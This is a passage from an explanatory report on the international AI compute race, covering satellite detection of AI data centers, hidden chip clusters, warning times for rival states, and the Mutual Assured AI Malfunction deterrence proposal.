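This simple calculation overstates the latecomer's position because it ignores how much the leader grows in the meantime. It still explains why sensible people reach opposite answers. For a contest decided by the end of 2028, an analyst should count working compute, plus any chips a state has in hand or on firm order and can install in a data center with enough power. For a rivalry that lasts through the 2030s, leaving out China's power stations or the fabs the United States is building would be a serious mistake.

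Security writers disagree about what kind of contest this is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House produced with RAND, discusses whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain years before human-level AI or in a fast race to reach it. *AI and International Security* (2026), written for OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, discusses the resources behind national power alongside deterrence and military force, which is a reason to look beyond the chips running today.

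Hendrycks and colleagues stress working compute, but they also want more chip fabs in the United States. That would make little sense if only the next two years counted, so they see some value in capacity that takes longer to build.

A state can also lose working compute to attack. Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. A state with spare buildings, chips on order and experienced crews would recover much sooner than one that rented everything it used.

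### How much warning would rivals get?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find AI data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs large water-cooled chillers or arrays of cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every site above it in a small sample and missed every site below it, so intelligence agencies may well do better.

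Deliberately hidden clusters are harder to rule out. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025 to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for and roughly limit the size of the largest hidden cluster. They think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but can't exclude it.

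A hidden cluster of that size would need about 1,000 days for the 5 × 10²⁷-operation training run, so it isn't much of a threat as a frontier training site, but it could run a million copies of a model trained elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that inspectors would struggle to find underwater sites, or training spread over many small clusters. It suggests checking data center suppliers' records, since a site needs many specialized parts besides chips.

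Burying a large site would hide it better, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long. A 16-month project would then take four to almost seven years.

How much warning a rival gets depends on the route the state takes.

| Route | What a satellite shows | Warning before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over chips that are already running | Nothing new | None from orbit |
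| Converting an existing building | Site work, then cooling equipment | 4–8 months |
| Building on bare land | Land clearing, foundations, roofs | About 16 months |
| Building a leading-edge fab | A very large construction site | At least 2–3 years |

The fastest routes give rivals the least warning. If a government redirected the chips at an existing campus from customers to a secret training run, the buildings and chillers would look the same as before. To detect the switch, rivals would have to notice slower service, canceled contracts or engineers who had stopped publishing, or have a source inside.

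A conversion also gives weaker warning than the 4 to 8 months in the table implies. At Colossus 2, the first sign was land clearing next to a warehouse, which could have been for many things. The chillers that made its purpose clear appear in Epoch's image of 8 September 2025, about six weeks before the first cluster started. The public knew what xAI was building because the company had announced it, which a state trying to hide a data center wouldn't do.

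The Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images didn't always match company announcements about sites in Memphis and the Emirates, so independent images are valuable. But images can't show how many chips a site holds, what type they are or what they are used for. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this weakens any plan that depends on noticing a rival's progress in time.

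Hendrycks and colleagues propose one such plan, a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. The plan depends on rivals seeing the attempt, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project that large would be easy to spot from orbit. That is probably true of the buildings, but a breakthrough in algorithms at an existing site would not be visible that way. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford also doubts that the scheme would hold.

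Rivals can also use the warning to build. If a state starts a campus on bare land, and a rival with similar land, power and chip supply notices after two months and starts its own, the rival finishes about two months behind. If the first campus takes 16 months and the rival needs 30, the rival finishes at least 14 months behind, however early it notices.
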